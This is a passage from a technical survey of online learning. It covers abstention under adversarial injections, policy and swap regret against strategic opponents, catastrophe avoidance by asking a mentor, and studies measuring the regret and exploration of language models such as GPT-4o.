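The best algorithm for a known distribution comes from Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, which appeared in November. It measures the remaining uncertainty with a single number, the weighted shattering potential. Let V be the set of rules that are still possible, d the VC dimension, and ρₖ(V) the probability that V shatters k fresh clean inputs. The potential is

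Θ(V) = Σₖ βᵏ ρₖ(V), for k from 0 to d

where β is a number that the designer picks and ρ₀ is 1 as long as V contains any rule. For each input x, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Split V into the rules that label x as 0 and those that label it as 1, and compute the potential of each part.
2. If both potentials are above three quarters of Θ(V), abstain.
3. Otherwise predict the label of the part with the higher potential.
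4. After a mistake, discard the rules that made the same prediction.

For thresholds with uniformly distributed scores, the potential is 1 + β times the width of the uncertain interval. With β = 10,000, it starts at 10,001. An adversary that keeps sending the midpoint causes 14 mistakes, each of which halves the interval, so the width falls to 1/16,384 and the potential to 1.61. Each half of the remaining interval has a potential of 1.31, which is 81% of the whole interval's potential, so the learner abstains on the midpoint from then on. The adversary can send the midpoint thousands more times without adding to either count. A clean message falls in the interval about once in 16,000 rounds.

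**Mistakes.** The learner predicts only if the part with the lower potential has at most three quarters of Θ(V), and a mistake leaves exactly that part. Each mistake therefore cuts the potential by at least a quarter. The potential starts at (1 + β)ᵈ at most and never falls below 1, because the correct rule always stays in V. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

**Abstentions.** If both parts of V shatter the same k inputs, V shatters those inputs together with x. The potentials of the two parts therefore add up to at most Θ(V) plus an extra term, which measures how likely V is to shatter x along with fresh clean inputs. The learner abstains only if the two potentials add up to more than 1.5 Θ(V), which requires the extra term to exceed Θ(V)/2. If x is a clean draw, x and k fresh inputs are k + 1 clean draws. The potential gives k + 1 draws β times as much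 weight as the extra term does, so the extra term averages at most Θ(V)/β. The chance that it exceeds Θ(V)/2 is therefore at most 2/β.

Setting β = T limits the expected number of clean abstentions to two over the whole run. With T = 10,000, the mistake bound is about 32 (9.21/0.288) per unit of VC dimension. The bounds hold even if the adversary chooses its injections based on everything that has happened so far.

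Goel and colleagues had tracked the shattering probabilities one at a time, which gave d² log T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions. For a VC dimension d of 10 and T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 921 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions, compared with 320 and two for the new algorithm. They had conjectured that the number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to d. These results are statistical, though, and computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d.

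### When the clean distribution is unknown

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution can't easily estimate it, because its records mix clean and injected inputs. It could instead measure what fraction of its past inputs remain unresolved. A set of past inputs is unresolved if the rules could still give it every combination of labels once the labels of all other past inputs are fixed. With thresholds, for example, the highest harmless score and the lowest spam score are each unresolved. But the adversary can distort this fraction. If it sends 1,000 copies of an old message, the copies fix one another's labels, so the fraction drops even though the learner has learned nothing.

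Blanchard and colleagues instead use a weighted count, which adds βᵏ for every unresolved set of k inputs. In a simple version of their algorithm, this count replaces the potential in the rule above, and β is now small. Each new input multiplies the count by at most 1 + β, and each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter. The count starts at 1 and can't fall below that, so the learner makes at most about 3.5βT mistakes.

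The bound on abstentions relies on the clean inputs being equally likely to arrive in any order. In any history, at most about 2d/β inputs would have made the learner abstain if they had arrived last. An oblivious adversary fixes its injections in advance, so reordering the clean inputs doesn't change the injections. The latest of i clean inputs is therefore equally likely to be any of the i, and the chance that the learner abstains on it is at most about 2d/(βi). With d = 1, T = 10,000 and β = 0.01, the bounds are about 330 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions on clean inputs. If the learner knew the distribution, the bounds would be 32 mistakes and two abstentions.

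The full algorithm gives older inputs more weight, which removes a factor of log T from the abstentions. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, the designer can choose β so that the learner makes

- at most on the order of T^α mistakes
- at most on the order of dT^(1−α) clean abstentions in expectation.

Over 10,000 rounds with d = 1 and ignoring constants, the designer could choose 10 mistakes and 1,000 clean abstentions, or 100 of each.

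No learner can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor. The proof builds on a construction in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026). In an example with folders, the system is 100 levels deep and every folder contains 100 subfolders. The correct rule gives label 1 to the folders on one path from top to bottom and 0 to all others. The class of such rules has VC dimension 1. The 10,000 rounds form 100 blocks. Each block shows random subfolders of the next folder on the path, and only one of that folder's 100 subfolders has label 1.

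The adversary picks one block at random to be clean and injects the inputs in all the others. The learner can't tell which block is clean, so an abstention has a 1% chance of counting as an error. Predicting 0 has about a 1% chance of being wrong until the right subfolder appears. Either option adds about 0.01 expected errors per round, and what the learner learns in one block doesn't help in the next. The total number of expected errors is on the order of √T, or 100. A learner that knew the clean distribution would recognise the clean block and could abstain on all the others without penalty.

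Researchers reached the matching bounds in three steps during 2026. The table shows the guarantees with the two kinds of error balanced, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Rules covered | Mistakes plus clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2023 | VC dimension 1 | √T |
| Edelman and Goel, February 2026 | straight lines in a plane | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard, February 2026 | any finite VC dimension | d² T^(3/4) |
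| Blanchard and colleagues, November 2026 | any finite VC dimension | √(dT) |

The third result, from *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026), was the first to cover every class with a finite VC dimension. Their algorithm guesses which past inputs were clean, runs a separate learner for each guess and combines the answers. The last two rows are for oblivious adversaries.

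### Adaptive adversaries and hidden labels

If the adversary is adaptive, reordering the clean inputs could also change the injected inputs, so the argument about order no longer holds. When the distribution is unknown, nobody yet knows whether every class with finite VC dimension is learnable against such an adversary.

The known results cover classes with extra structure, including linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of p features with a threshold. For linear rules, Blanchard and colleagues get the same tradeoff between powers of T, but with factors of p⁵ log⁵ T. Those factors make the bound exceed the number of rounds even with two features and a million rounds. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) proves much better bounds. In the same example, they allow about 30,000 mistakes and 1,500 clean abstentions, ignoring constants.

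In some settings, the learner sees the correct label only when it answers, as when a filter blocks doubtful messages and nobody checks them. This makes no difference if the learner knows the distribution, because the algorithm uses labels only after mistakes. Otherwise, the learner can't simply ignore unlabeled inputs, because its own decisions determine which inputs go unlabeled. Blanchard and colleagues solve this by keeping every input without its label and using labels only to eliminate rules after a mistake. Against an oblivious adversary, this preserves the tradeoff up to constants and adds at most on the order of d log³ T clean abstentions.

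### What if some labels are wrong?

Most of these guarantees depend on correct labels. Suppose the true spam threshold is 0.5 and the adversary gets a harmless message with a score of 0.2 labelled as spam. A learner that treats this label as correct will place the threshold at 0.2 or lower, and will mislabel every harmless message with a score between 0.2 and 0.5 instead of abstaining.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies thresholds when each label is randomly flipped with a fixed probability below one half. The adversary still chooses the injected inputs but not their labels, and the learner knows the clean distribution. The learner collects a batch of labels from the middle of the uncertain interval before discarding any thresholds. On average, it makes at most one mistake relative to the correct rule, but it needs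 many more abstentions. If one label in ten is wrong, the bound for a million rounds is about 28,000 abstentions on clean inputs, compared with about 28 when all labels are correct.

Montasser allows the adversary to choose every label. The algorithm uses brackets, which are pairs of rules that agree on some inputs and differ on others. Wherever the two rules agree, any rule between them gives the same answer, so a learner that answers only there never makes a mistake that the rule in between wouldn't make. The algorithm runs a version of Hedge over many brackets and rebuilds them at regular intervals. Each bracket's two rules must agree on every past input, so they agree on the clean ones, whichever those are. Once the learner has seen enough clean inputs, the two rules rarely differ on a new clean one.

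For linear rules and some neural networks, the learner makes on the order of T^(2/3) more mistakes than the best single rule, ignoring logarithmic factors, and abstains on about that many clean inputs. This also holds against adaptive adversaries. But the best single rule is the one that does best on the whole stream, including the injected inputs. If an adversary injects more than half of the stream and gives those inputs reversed labels, that rule may be wrong on every clean input, and the guarantee then doesn't protect ordinary users.

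### What if abstaining has a cost?

In some systems, it is realistic not to penalize the learner for abstaining on injected inputs. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take so that it can start work early. If the processor abstains, it waits for the answer, so an attacker who makes it abstain leaves it no worse off than a processor that never guesses.

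In the threshold example, an adversary that sends the midpoint 5,000 times causes 14 mistakes and 4,986 abstentions. The model counts none of these abstentions, but under human review a person has to check each of those messages, so the adversary can overwhelm the reviewers without affecting the learner's guarantee. Abstaining must also be safe, whether the learner hands control to a driver or asks a mentor before an irreversible step.

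Penalizing every abstention would make the problem much harder. Yu and Blanchard argue that the learner essentially must be allowed to abstain on injected inputs without penalty if the adversary may inject a large share of the stream. According to Montasser, even intervals cannot be learned with abstention when all inputs are adversarial.

The operator also can't check how well the learner is doing on clean inputs. As Heinzler points out, the learner never finds out which inputs were injected, so it can't count its abstentions on clean ones. A rise in abstentions, like an alarm from a change detector, could mean an attack or a change in ordinary users. If ordinary users have changed, the guarantee no longer applies, because it assumes that clean inputs keep coming from one distribution, or at least arrive in random order.

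### Adversaries that must add randomness

Another approach requires the learner to answer every time but limits the adversary. A smoothed adversary chooses the distribution from which each input is drawn, instead of the input itself. No input may be more than 1/σ times as likely under this distribution as under a fixed base distribution, where σ is between 0 and 1. With σ = 1, all inputs are independent draws from the base distribution. As σ approaches 0, the adversary can concentrate its distribution on a smaller set of inputs.

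If the base distribution is uniform and σ = 0.01, the adversary in the threshold example must spread each choice over at least 1% of the possible scores. It can still aim at the uncertain interval, but once that interval is narrower than 0.0001, at most one message in 100 falls inside it, so the midpoint strategy stops working.

A learner can learn every class with a finite VC dimension d against a smoothed adversary for any σ above 0. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to know the base distribution, σ or the horizon T. In each round, it adds random noise to the losses on past inputs and picks the rule that fits them best. Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithms, even if the adversary chooses the labels and reacts to the learner. With d = 1, σ = 0.01 and a million rounds,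 that is about 10,000, ten times the value at σ = 1.

*Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) extends the idea to adversaries restricted to any given set of distributions and characterises which sets make learning possible. For linear rules and several other classes, the learner doesn't need to know the set in advance.

Smoothness is plausible when noise affects every input, as with measurements from a sensor. It is much less plausible when a spammer chooses the exact wording of each message. The abstention model allows for such precise attacks, but someone has to deal with the messages that the learner declines to label.

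## When does low regret fail to protect against a strategic opponent?

Regret calculations use the losses as they occurred, but suppliers, sellers and rival bidders might have reacted differently if the learner had made other choices. A learner can therefore have no regret while an opponent ruins or exploits it.

### Losses that depend on earlier choices

Suppose a shop has one supplier and pays either promptly or late in each round. If it pays promptly in round 1, its loss is 0 in every round. If it pays late in round 1, the supplier charges the highest price from then on, and the shop's loss is 1 in every later round whatever it does. Over a million rounds, a shop that pays late in round 1 loses 999,999, but its regret is zero because both actions have the same loss in each round.

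Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that regret imagines an impossible situation, in which the learner secretly plays another arm while the adversary goes on reacting to the original choices. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner with what an arm would have cost if the learner had really played it throughout. If ℓₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the loss in round t after the choices a₁ to aₜ, policy regret is

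E[Σₜ ℓₜ(A₁, …, Aₜ)] − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a, …, a)

For the shop this is 999,999. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret and pseudo-regret are the same.

The two measures can also give very different results for a standard algorithm. Arora and colleagues consider an adversary who recomputes Exp3's probabilities from the learner's past choices and sets each arm's loss equal to its probability. With two arms, Exp3 then loses at least 1/2 per round on average, or 500,000 in a million rounds. Its probabilities settle near 50%, so the losses assigned to each arm also total about 500,000, and regret is small. But a learner that always chose the same arm would have lowered that arm's probability, and therefore its loss. With the learning rate given earlier for Exp3, it would have lost only about 830 in total.

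No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. With two arms, any learner plays one of them in round 1 with probability at least 1/2. An adversary who knows the algorithm can set the loss in every later round to 1 if the learner starts with that arm and to 0 if it starts with the other, whatever it plays afterwards. The expected policy regret is then at least (T − 1)/2.

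### Opponents with short memories

The impossibility proof relies on an adversary that remembers all of the learner's past choices. Arora and colleagues show that a simple change to an ordinary bandit algorithm is enough when the losses depend only on the current choice and the previous m choices. The learner divides the run into blocks of τ rounds, plays one arm throughout each block, and passes the block's average loss to the algorithm as if it were the loss from a single round.

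In the first m rounds of a block, the adversary may still be reacting to the previous arm, which costs at most m per block. After that, the losses are the ones that a learner who had always played this arm would face. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

Longer blocks waste fewer rounds on old reactions but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When R grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the best block length τ is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret is of order T^(2/3). For Exp3 with two arms, a million rounds and a supplier who remembers only the previous payment, the best block length is about 47 rounds. The bound on policy regret is then about 43,000, compared with about 3,100 for ordinary regret under the same analysis.

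This rate is close to the best possible, even when the adversary reacts only by adding a loss each time the learner changes arms. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains why. The losses of two arms can drift up and down together, so the learner can find out which is better only by switching between them. Switching about T^(2/3) times adds about that much to the learner's regret. A learner that switches much less often can't find the better arm, and its regret grows by about T^(−1/3) per round. The proof needed unbounded losses, but *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) extended the result, up to logarithmic factors, to losses between 0 and 1.

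Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settled the exact rate in November. With a charge of 1 per switch, the lowest achievable total of regret and charges is of order

K^(1/3) T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K)

or T if that is smaller. For two arms and a million rounds, the logarithm lowers the figure by a factor of about 5.6, ignoring constants. Playing one arm per block can't achieve this. Gan's algorithm makes up to four switches at random times inside each block and gives most weight to the losses just before and after a switch, when the common drift has had little time to act. It applies to switching charges, not to every opponent with a short memory.

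A strict limit on memory is a strong assumption about a person or a company. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) criticises it for that reason and instead assumes that players behave similarly after similar histories. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) keeps the limit but lets the learner and the opponent choose whole policies in a changing environment they only partly observe.

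### Luring a predictable learner

The supplier in the example gains nothing from its grudge. A more typical opponent wants a profit, and may treat the learner well for a while to get it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer that learns how to bid. The item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 0.25 per round.

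The seller can do better by giving the item away to a buyer who bids 1 in the first half of the run, then charging 1 for it in the second half. The buyer runs a separate copy of an algorithm such as Exp3 for each value the item can have. When the item is worth 0.50, bidding 1 earns the buyer 0.50 per round in the first half and loses 0.50 per round in the second. The buyer's total gain from bidding 1 therefore stays positive until the end, and the buyer keeps overpaying. When the item is worth 0.25, the total reaches zero two thirds of the way through the run, and the buyer then stops bidding 1. The seller earns an average of 1/3 per round. With more elaborate schedules, the seller can earn almost the item's full average value of 0.50.

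Braverman and colleagues call learners that can be exploited this way "mean-based". A mean-based learner rarely plays an arm whose total loss is clearly higher than another's. Exp3, Hedge and many other low-regret algorithms are mean-based, so an opponent can predict their choices from the running loss totals, even though the algorithms choose randomly.

An opponent can exploit UCB algorithms in a similar way. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes games in which the opponent gives an arm good early results, so that the learner overrates it, and later profits from the learner's optimism.

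### A game against a patient opponent

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that the problem also occurs outside auctions. The table gives a rescaled version of the paper's game. In each round the opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column.

| Opponent plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | loss 0.45, opponent gains 0 | loss 1, opponent gains −1 | loss 0.5, opponent gains −1 |
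| Bottom | loss 1, opponent gains 0 | loss 0, opponent gains −1 | loss 0.5, opponent gains 1 |

The Stackelberg value is a natural benchmark for the opponent. It is the most the opponent can gain per round by announcing a fixed mixture of rows and letting the learner choose its best reply. Here the opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 1. If the opponent plays Bottom half the time or less, it gains nothing on average from either Right or Left. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

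Now suppose the opponent plays Top for 500,000 rounds, then Bottom for another 500,000, against a learner that always plays the column with the lowest total loss so far.

1. During the first half, the learner plays Left. At the end, the totals are 225,000 for Left, 250,000 for Right and 500,000 for Middle.
2. The opponent switches to Bottom. Left now loses 1 per round, but it takes 50,000 rounds for its total to catch up with Right's.
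3. The learner switches to Right and stays there for the remaining 450,000 rounds, because Middle's total is still higher. The opponent gains 1 in each of them.

The opponent gains 450,000, an average of 0.45 per round. The learner loses 500,000, the same as it would have lost by always playing Middle or Right, so its regret is zero. A mean-based algorithm moves between columns more gradually, but Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent's gain still grows in proportion to T. A best-of-both-worlds guarantee wouldn't rule this out, since it bounds only regret.

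Low regret is enough to hold the opponent to its Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions, or if the opponent gains exactly what the learner loses. In the second case, the opponent has nothing to lure the learner with, because anything it gives the learner is its own loss.

### Why low swap regret caps the opponent's gain

In the 450,000 rounds when the learner played Right, the opponent always played Bottom, and Middle would have cost nothing. Swap regret measures such missed improvements. It compares the learner's loss with what it would have been under the best rule of the form "whenever you played this arm, play that one instead":

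Σₜ ℓₜ(Aₜ) − min over π of Σₜ ℓₜ(π(Aₜ))

Here π assigns each arm a replacement, which may be the arm itself. In the game, replacing Right with Middle would have saved 225,000, and no replacement for Left would have saved anything, so the swap regret is 225,000.

Deng and colleagues prove that against a learner with low swap regret, the opponent's total gain over T rounds is at most T times its Stackelberg value, plus an amount that grows more slowly than T. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. If the learner's swap regret is low, Right must be close to the best reply to the mixture of rows that the opponent played in the rounds where the learner played Right. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent can gain from any mixture when the learner plays its best reply, so the opponent can't have gained much more than that per round in this group. The same argument applies to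 Left and Middle.

Blum and Mansour found a way to turn any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that the resulting algorithm in effect keeps a separate record for each action. When the learner moves to Right, it starts a new record that contains only rounds in which the opponent played Bottom. Middle looks better almost at once, so the old totals that the opponent spent many rounds building up no longer help it.

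The cap can take many rounds to limit the opponent's gains. Hartline gives an example in which the opponent gains 1 whenever the learner plays Left, although Right is better for the learner by a small amount ε. The Stackelberg value is 0, but each play of Left adds only ε to the learner's swap regret. If ε is 0.001 and the guarantee allows swap regret of √T, the learner can play Left in each of the first million rounds without violating the guarantee.

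Low swap regret is also necessary to protect against a strategic opponent. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, an opponent in some game can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T. Low swap regret isn't enough in games where players have private information or move several times in turn. Hartline credits Arunachaleswaran and colleagues with finding in 2025 that such games need stronger conditions.

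The Stackelberg value can still favor the opponent, since it is at least what the opponent would get in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. An opponent can secure almost this value against any low-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is pointless. According to *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret can do no better in the long run than to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round.

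Real opponents may earn less than the theoretical maximum, because finding the most profitable sequence of moves against a given learner can be computationally hard, as *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows. This gives the learner limited protection, since the plan in the example was profitable and took no computation. The learner can also deceive the opponent. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) constructs a learner that keeps its swap regret low while acting as if it had different preferences, which misleads the opponent into giving up its Stackelberg strategy.

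### Irreversible mistakes

The shop's swap regret was already zero, so low swap regret would not have helped it. The shop got into trouble because one mistake was irreversible. Regret also adds up losses, so good rounds can offset bad ones, which makes little sense if a single loss can be a fatal crash.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats the loss ℓₜ in round t as the probability of a catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the values 1 − ℓₜ. A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds is very good by the usual standard, but if it comes from a risk of 0.001 in every round, the chance of survival is about e^(−1,000). Keeping the total risk near 1% over those million rounds requires an average risk per round of about one in 100 million.

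A learner can't reach such figures by trial and error. In this model it may instead ask a mentor, who shows what the mentor would do with the current input. The learner never observes the risks. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own, and the aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows while the learner asks in a shrinking share of rounds. The model also assumes "local generalization", meaning that using the mentor's action for a similar input adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L.

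Even so, the task is impossible in general. Suppose inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1 and there are a million rounds. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is safe in each. The wrong action has no risk at the edges of a section and a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Advice about one section doesn't help with the others. A learner that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is never in danger. More generally, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the largest possible value.

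The construction uses mentors that become more complicated as T grows. The positive theorem therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if a smoothed adversary chooses the inputs.

1. Run Hedge on a finite list of policies that approximates the class, and draw a policy from it in each round.
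2. With a small probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, find the nearest recorded input for which the mentor chose the action that the drawn policy proposes. If it is close, take that action. If not, ask the mentor and record the answer.

Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk of each. If inputs have n features, the regret over T rounds is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on T. With one feature and a million rounds, the learner makes on the order of 100 mistakes with a risk of 0.0001 each, for a total risk of 0.01, and asks 100,000 questions. With ten features, the total risk is 0.52 and the learner asks 720,000 questions. Including the logarithms raises even the one-feature bound on questions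 above a million, so the result proves that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't provide a usable safety margin.

Unlike the abstention bounds, the count includes every question, even those an adversary provokes. But the guarantee is only as good as the mentor, and it assumes local generalization. Without that assumption, a single mistake can be fatal however familiar the input looks, and the theorem fails even when inputs are smoothed and the VC dimension is finite.

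In a starker version of the shop's problem, one of two untried actions leads to permanent high reward and the other to permanent low reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They point out that some earlier work judges an agent only in the states it reaches, so an agent in Hell counts as a success because no action there is better than another. Their own definition of regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows a separate path, which is the same correction that policy regret makes.

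They prove that an agent can keep both this regret and the number of questions it asks growing more slowly than T, even with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. The impossibility result for policy regret doesn't apply because the mentor can show the agent which action to take before it has tried either. But the rules for how actions change the state must stay fixed, and the regret bound grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors, where n is the number of features. With ten features and a million rounds, this term is more than half of T.

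### The case for regret

Each of these remedies requires something the learner may lack, such as an opponent who forgets or a trustworthy mentor. Ordinary regret bounds hold against any opponent, but they matter most when the opponent gains what the learner loses. In that case, they guarantee the learner an average result close to the best it could secure against a perfect player.

Regret can also be checked from data. In an advertising auction, an analyst who knows the rules and all the bids can calculate what any other bid would have earned in each round. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Bing's auctions by Nekipelov and colleagues, who found that most bidders' behaviour was consistent with low regret. Such records aren't enough to check policy regret. The shop's accounts would show a loss of 1 in every round after the first, but not that a different first payment would have prevented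 those losses.

Checking an algorithm's regret takes far more data with bandit feedback, because the analyst has to estimate the losses of the actions not chosen. Hartline describes a test that distinguishes sellers' pricing algorithms with average swap regret below a chosen limit from those with more than twice that limit. For ten prices between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.05, an exploration probability of 1% for each price and a 5% chance of error, the formula for the required number of rounds gives about two billion, ignoring constants. The test can also wrongly pass an algorithm if the seller's true costs are unknown.

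If every player in a repeated game has low regret, the record of their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator drew rounds at random from this record and told all players to repeat their moves. At equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to one fixed action instead. If every player has low swap regret, the result is a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by deviating even after hearing the mediator's recommendation. Individual choices may cycle forever, and only their overall frequencies settle. Hartline stresses that simple algorithms reach these equilibria, whereas no fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in games in general.

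This argument requires the opponent to be a low-regret learner too, and a strategic opponent may prefer not to be. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that if one player keeps its swap regret low, the other can secure its own Stackelberg value by giving up learning. So when two such learners play each other, at least one has a reason to stop learning unless both already get close to their Stackelberg values.

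## Do language models behave like learners that are robust in both environments?

A language model can adapt to new data without any change to its weights, because its prompt can contain the history so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model is not guaranteed to follow Hedge or any other algorithm with a known regret bound, but researchers can still measure its regret. The models tested so far had low regret on many simple problems and high regret on some sequences designed against them. All the tests used small artificial tasks, standard datasets or simulated users, and none measured a deployed agent.

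### Regret tests on GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models, mostly with full feedback. In each round, the prompt listed every action's loss from all earlier rounds, and the model gave a probability for each action. The prompt didn't mention regret or explain how to use the history.

Some loss sequences were random, and others followed a straight line or a wave. The models also played repeated games against one another, including the prisoner's dilemma and 100 random games with three or four players. Each model saw only what its own actions would have earned.

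A finite run can't prove how regret grows as the number of rounds, T, increases, so the study used two statistical tests. The first counts how often the average regret per round falls from one round to the next. If falls were no more likely than rises, 18 or more falls in 24 comparisons would have a probability of about 1.1%. The second fits a line to the logarithm of regret against the logarithm of T. A slope below 1 suggests that regret grows more slowly than T, and √T growth gives a slope of 0.5.

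The first test is weak on its own. If regret rises by 1 in every third round, it grows linearly, but average regret still falls in two rounds out of three. In that case, the second test would give a slope close to 1.

The models passed in most settings, and GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL). The slopes below are from 500-round runs in which the prompt gave only each action's total loss.

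| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 |

A slope of 0.85 means that a run ten times as long has about seven times the regret, compared with about three times if regret grew as √T. GPT-4o's slope for the linear trend is also weak evidence, with a p-value of 0.5.

GPT-4 did well on a simple sequence in which two actions alternate as the better one, because it recognised the pattern. Park and colleagues then designed two harder sequences, described below with losses rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

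- **Noisy alternation.** The actions still take turns, but the worse one has a random loss between 0.9 and 1, and the better one's loss shrinks over time. A learner that always plays the action with the lower total is wrong in almost every round.
- **Adaptive losses.** The adversary sees the model's probabilities and gives a loss of 1 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. A model that always puts 70% on one of the actions loses 0.7 per round, while the better fixed action loses at most 0.5. Only probabilities near 50% keep regret low.

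In 20 runs of each, neither test could rule out linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo.

The study offers a possible explanation for the successes. Suppose the training text contains noisy evidence about several options, followed by the choice of someone who knew which was best. A model that learns to predict such choices will pick each option about as often as the evidence suggests it is best. Under Gaussian assumptions, this is the same as follow-the-perturbed-leader, a low-regret algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total loss and plays the action with the lowest result. A version of this algorithm fitted to GPT-4's choices predicted GPT-4's regret well on the problems GPT-4 handled, but not on the two it failed.

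These models are long out of date. In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar's *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* still described regret minimisation and exploration as unsolved for current language models, but the studies it cited for this were from 2024 and 2025. The failures therefore don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

### Exploration in random environments

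Under bandit feedback, a model also has to try actions it has little information about. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models explore too little and often fail to act on their knowledge. The paper studies fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which favours the model's own reasoning when that reasoning leads to higher rewards. *EVOLvE* (2024) instead used runs of a UCB algorithm as examples in the prompt or as training data.

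In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) have language models carry out the steps of Thompson sampling rather than relying on them to work out how to explore. One model call draws a guess about the environment that fits the evidence, another acts as if the guess were true, and a third updates a written summary of what is known and uncertain.

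On a five-armed bandit with a gap of 0.2, the GPT-4o version had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling. This required a temperature of 1.2, which makes the model's output more random. At a temperature of 1 or less, in many runs the model favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and Arumugam and Griffiths expect regret to grow linearly over a longer run.

In a small navigation task where the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, regret grew linearly with GPT-4o, but with o1-mini, a better model, it was about the same as for the ordinary algorithm. The agent made planning errors again in a larger version of the task. The same upgrade worsened the performance of another agent that simply read its full history and chose an action.

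A language model may not be needed. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) compared bandit algorithms on film recommendation and on sorting customer complaints by topic. Ordinary algorithms that received the text as lists of numbers generally matched or beat those built on language models, at a fraction of the cost. But when the reward depended on features of the text, the best language-model method had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for a linear version of UCB. The language models tested were Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are older open models.

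### Training on regret

In their 2024 study, Park and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to minimise regret directly. They drew several random loss sequences, computed the regret on each, and minimised a weighted average in which high-regret sequences count more. If each weight is the regret raised to the power k, a regret of 10 gets twice the weight of a regret of 5 when k = 1, and 32 times the weight when k = 5. As k and the number of sequences grow, minimising this average approaches minimising the worst-case regret. This training doesn't require labels for the right actions. The trained transformers did about as well as FTRL, even on the two sequences where GPT-4 did badly, though GPT-4 still had lower regret in the repeated games.

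Park and Ozdaglar's July 2026 analysis helps explain how such a simple network can learn this. In fictitious play, a player assumes that opponents will keep choosing their moves as often as they have so far, and plays the best reply. Smoothed fictitious play randomises instead, giving each action a probability proportional to

e^(−k × its total past loss)

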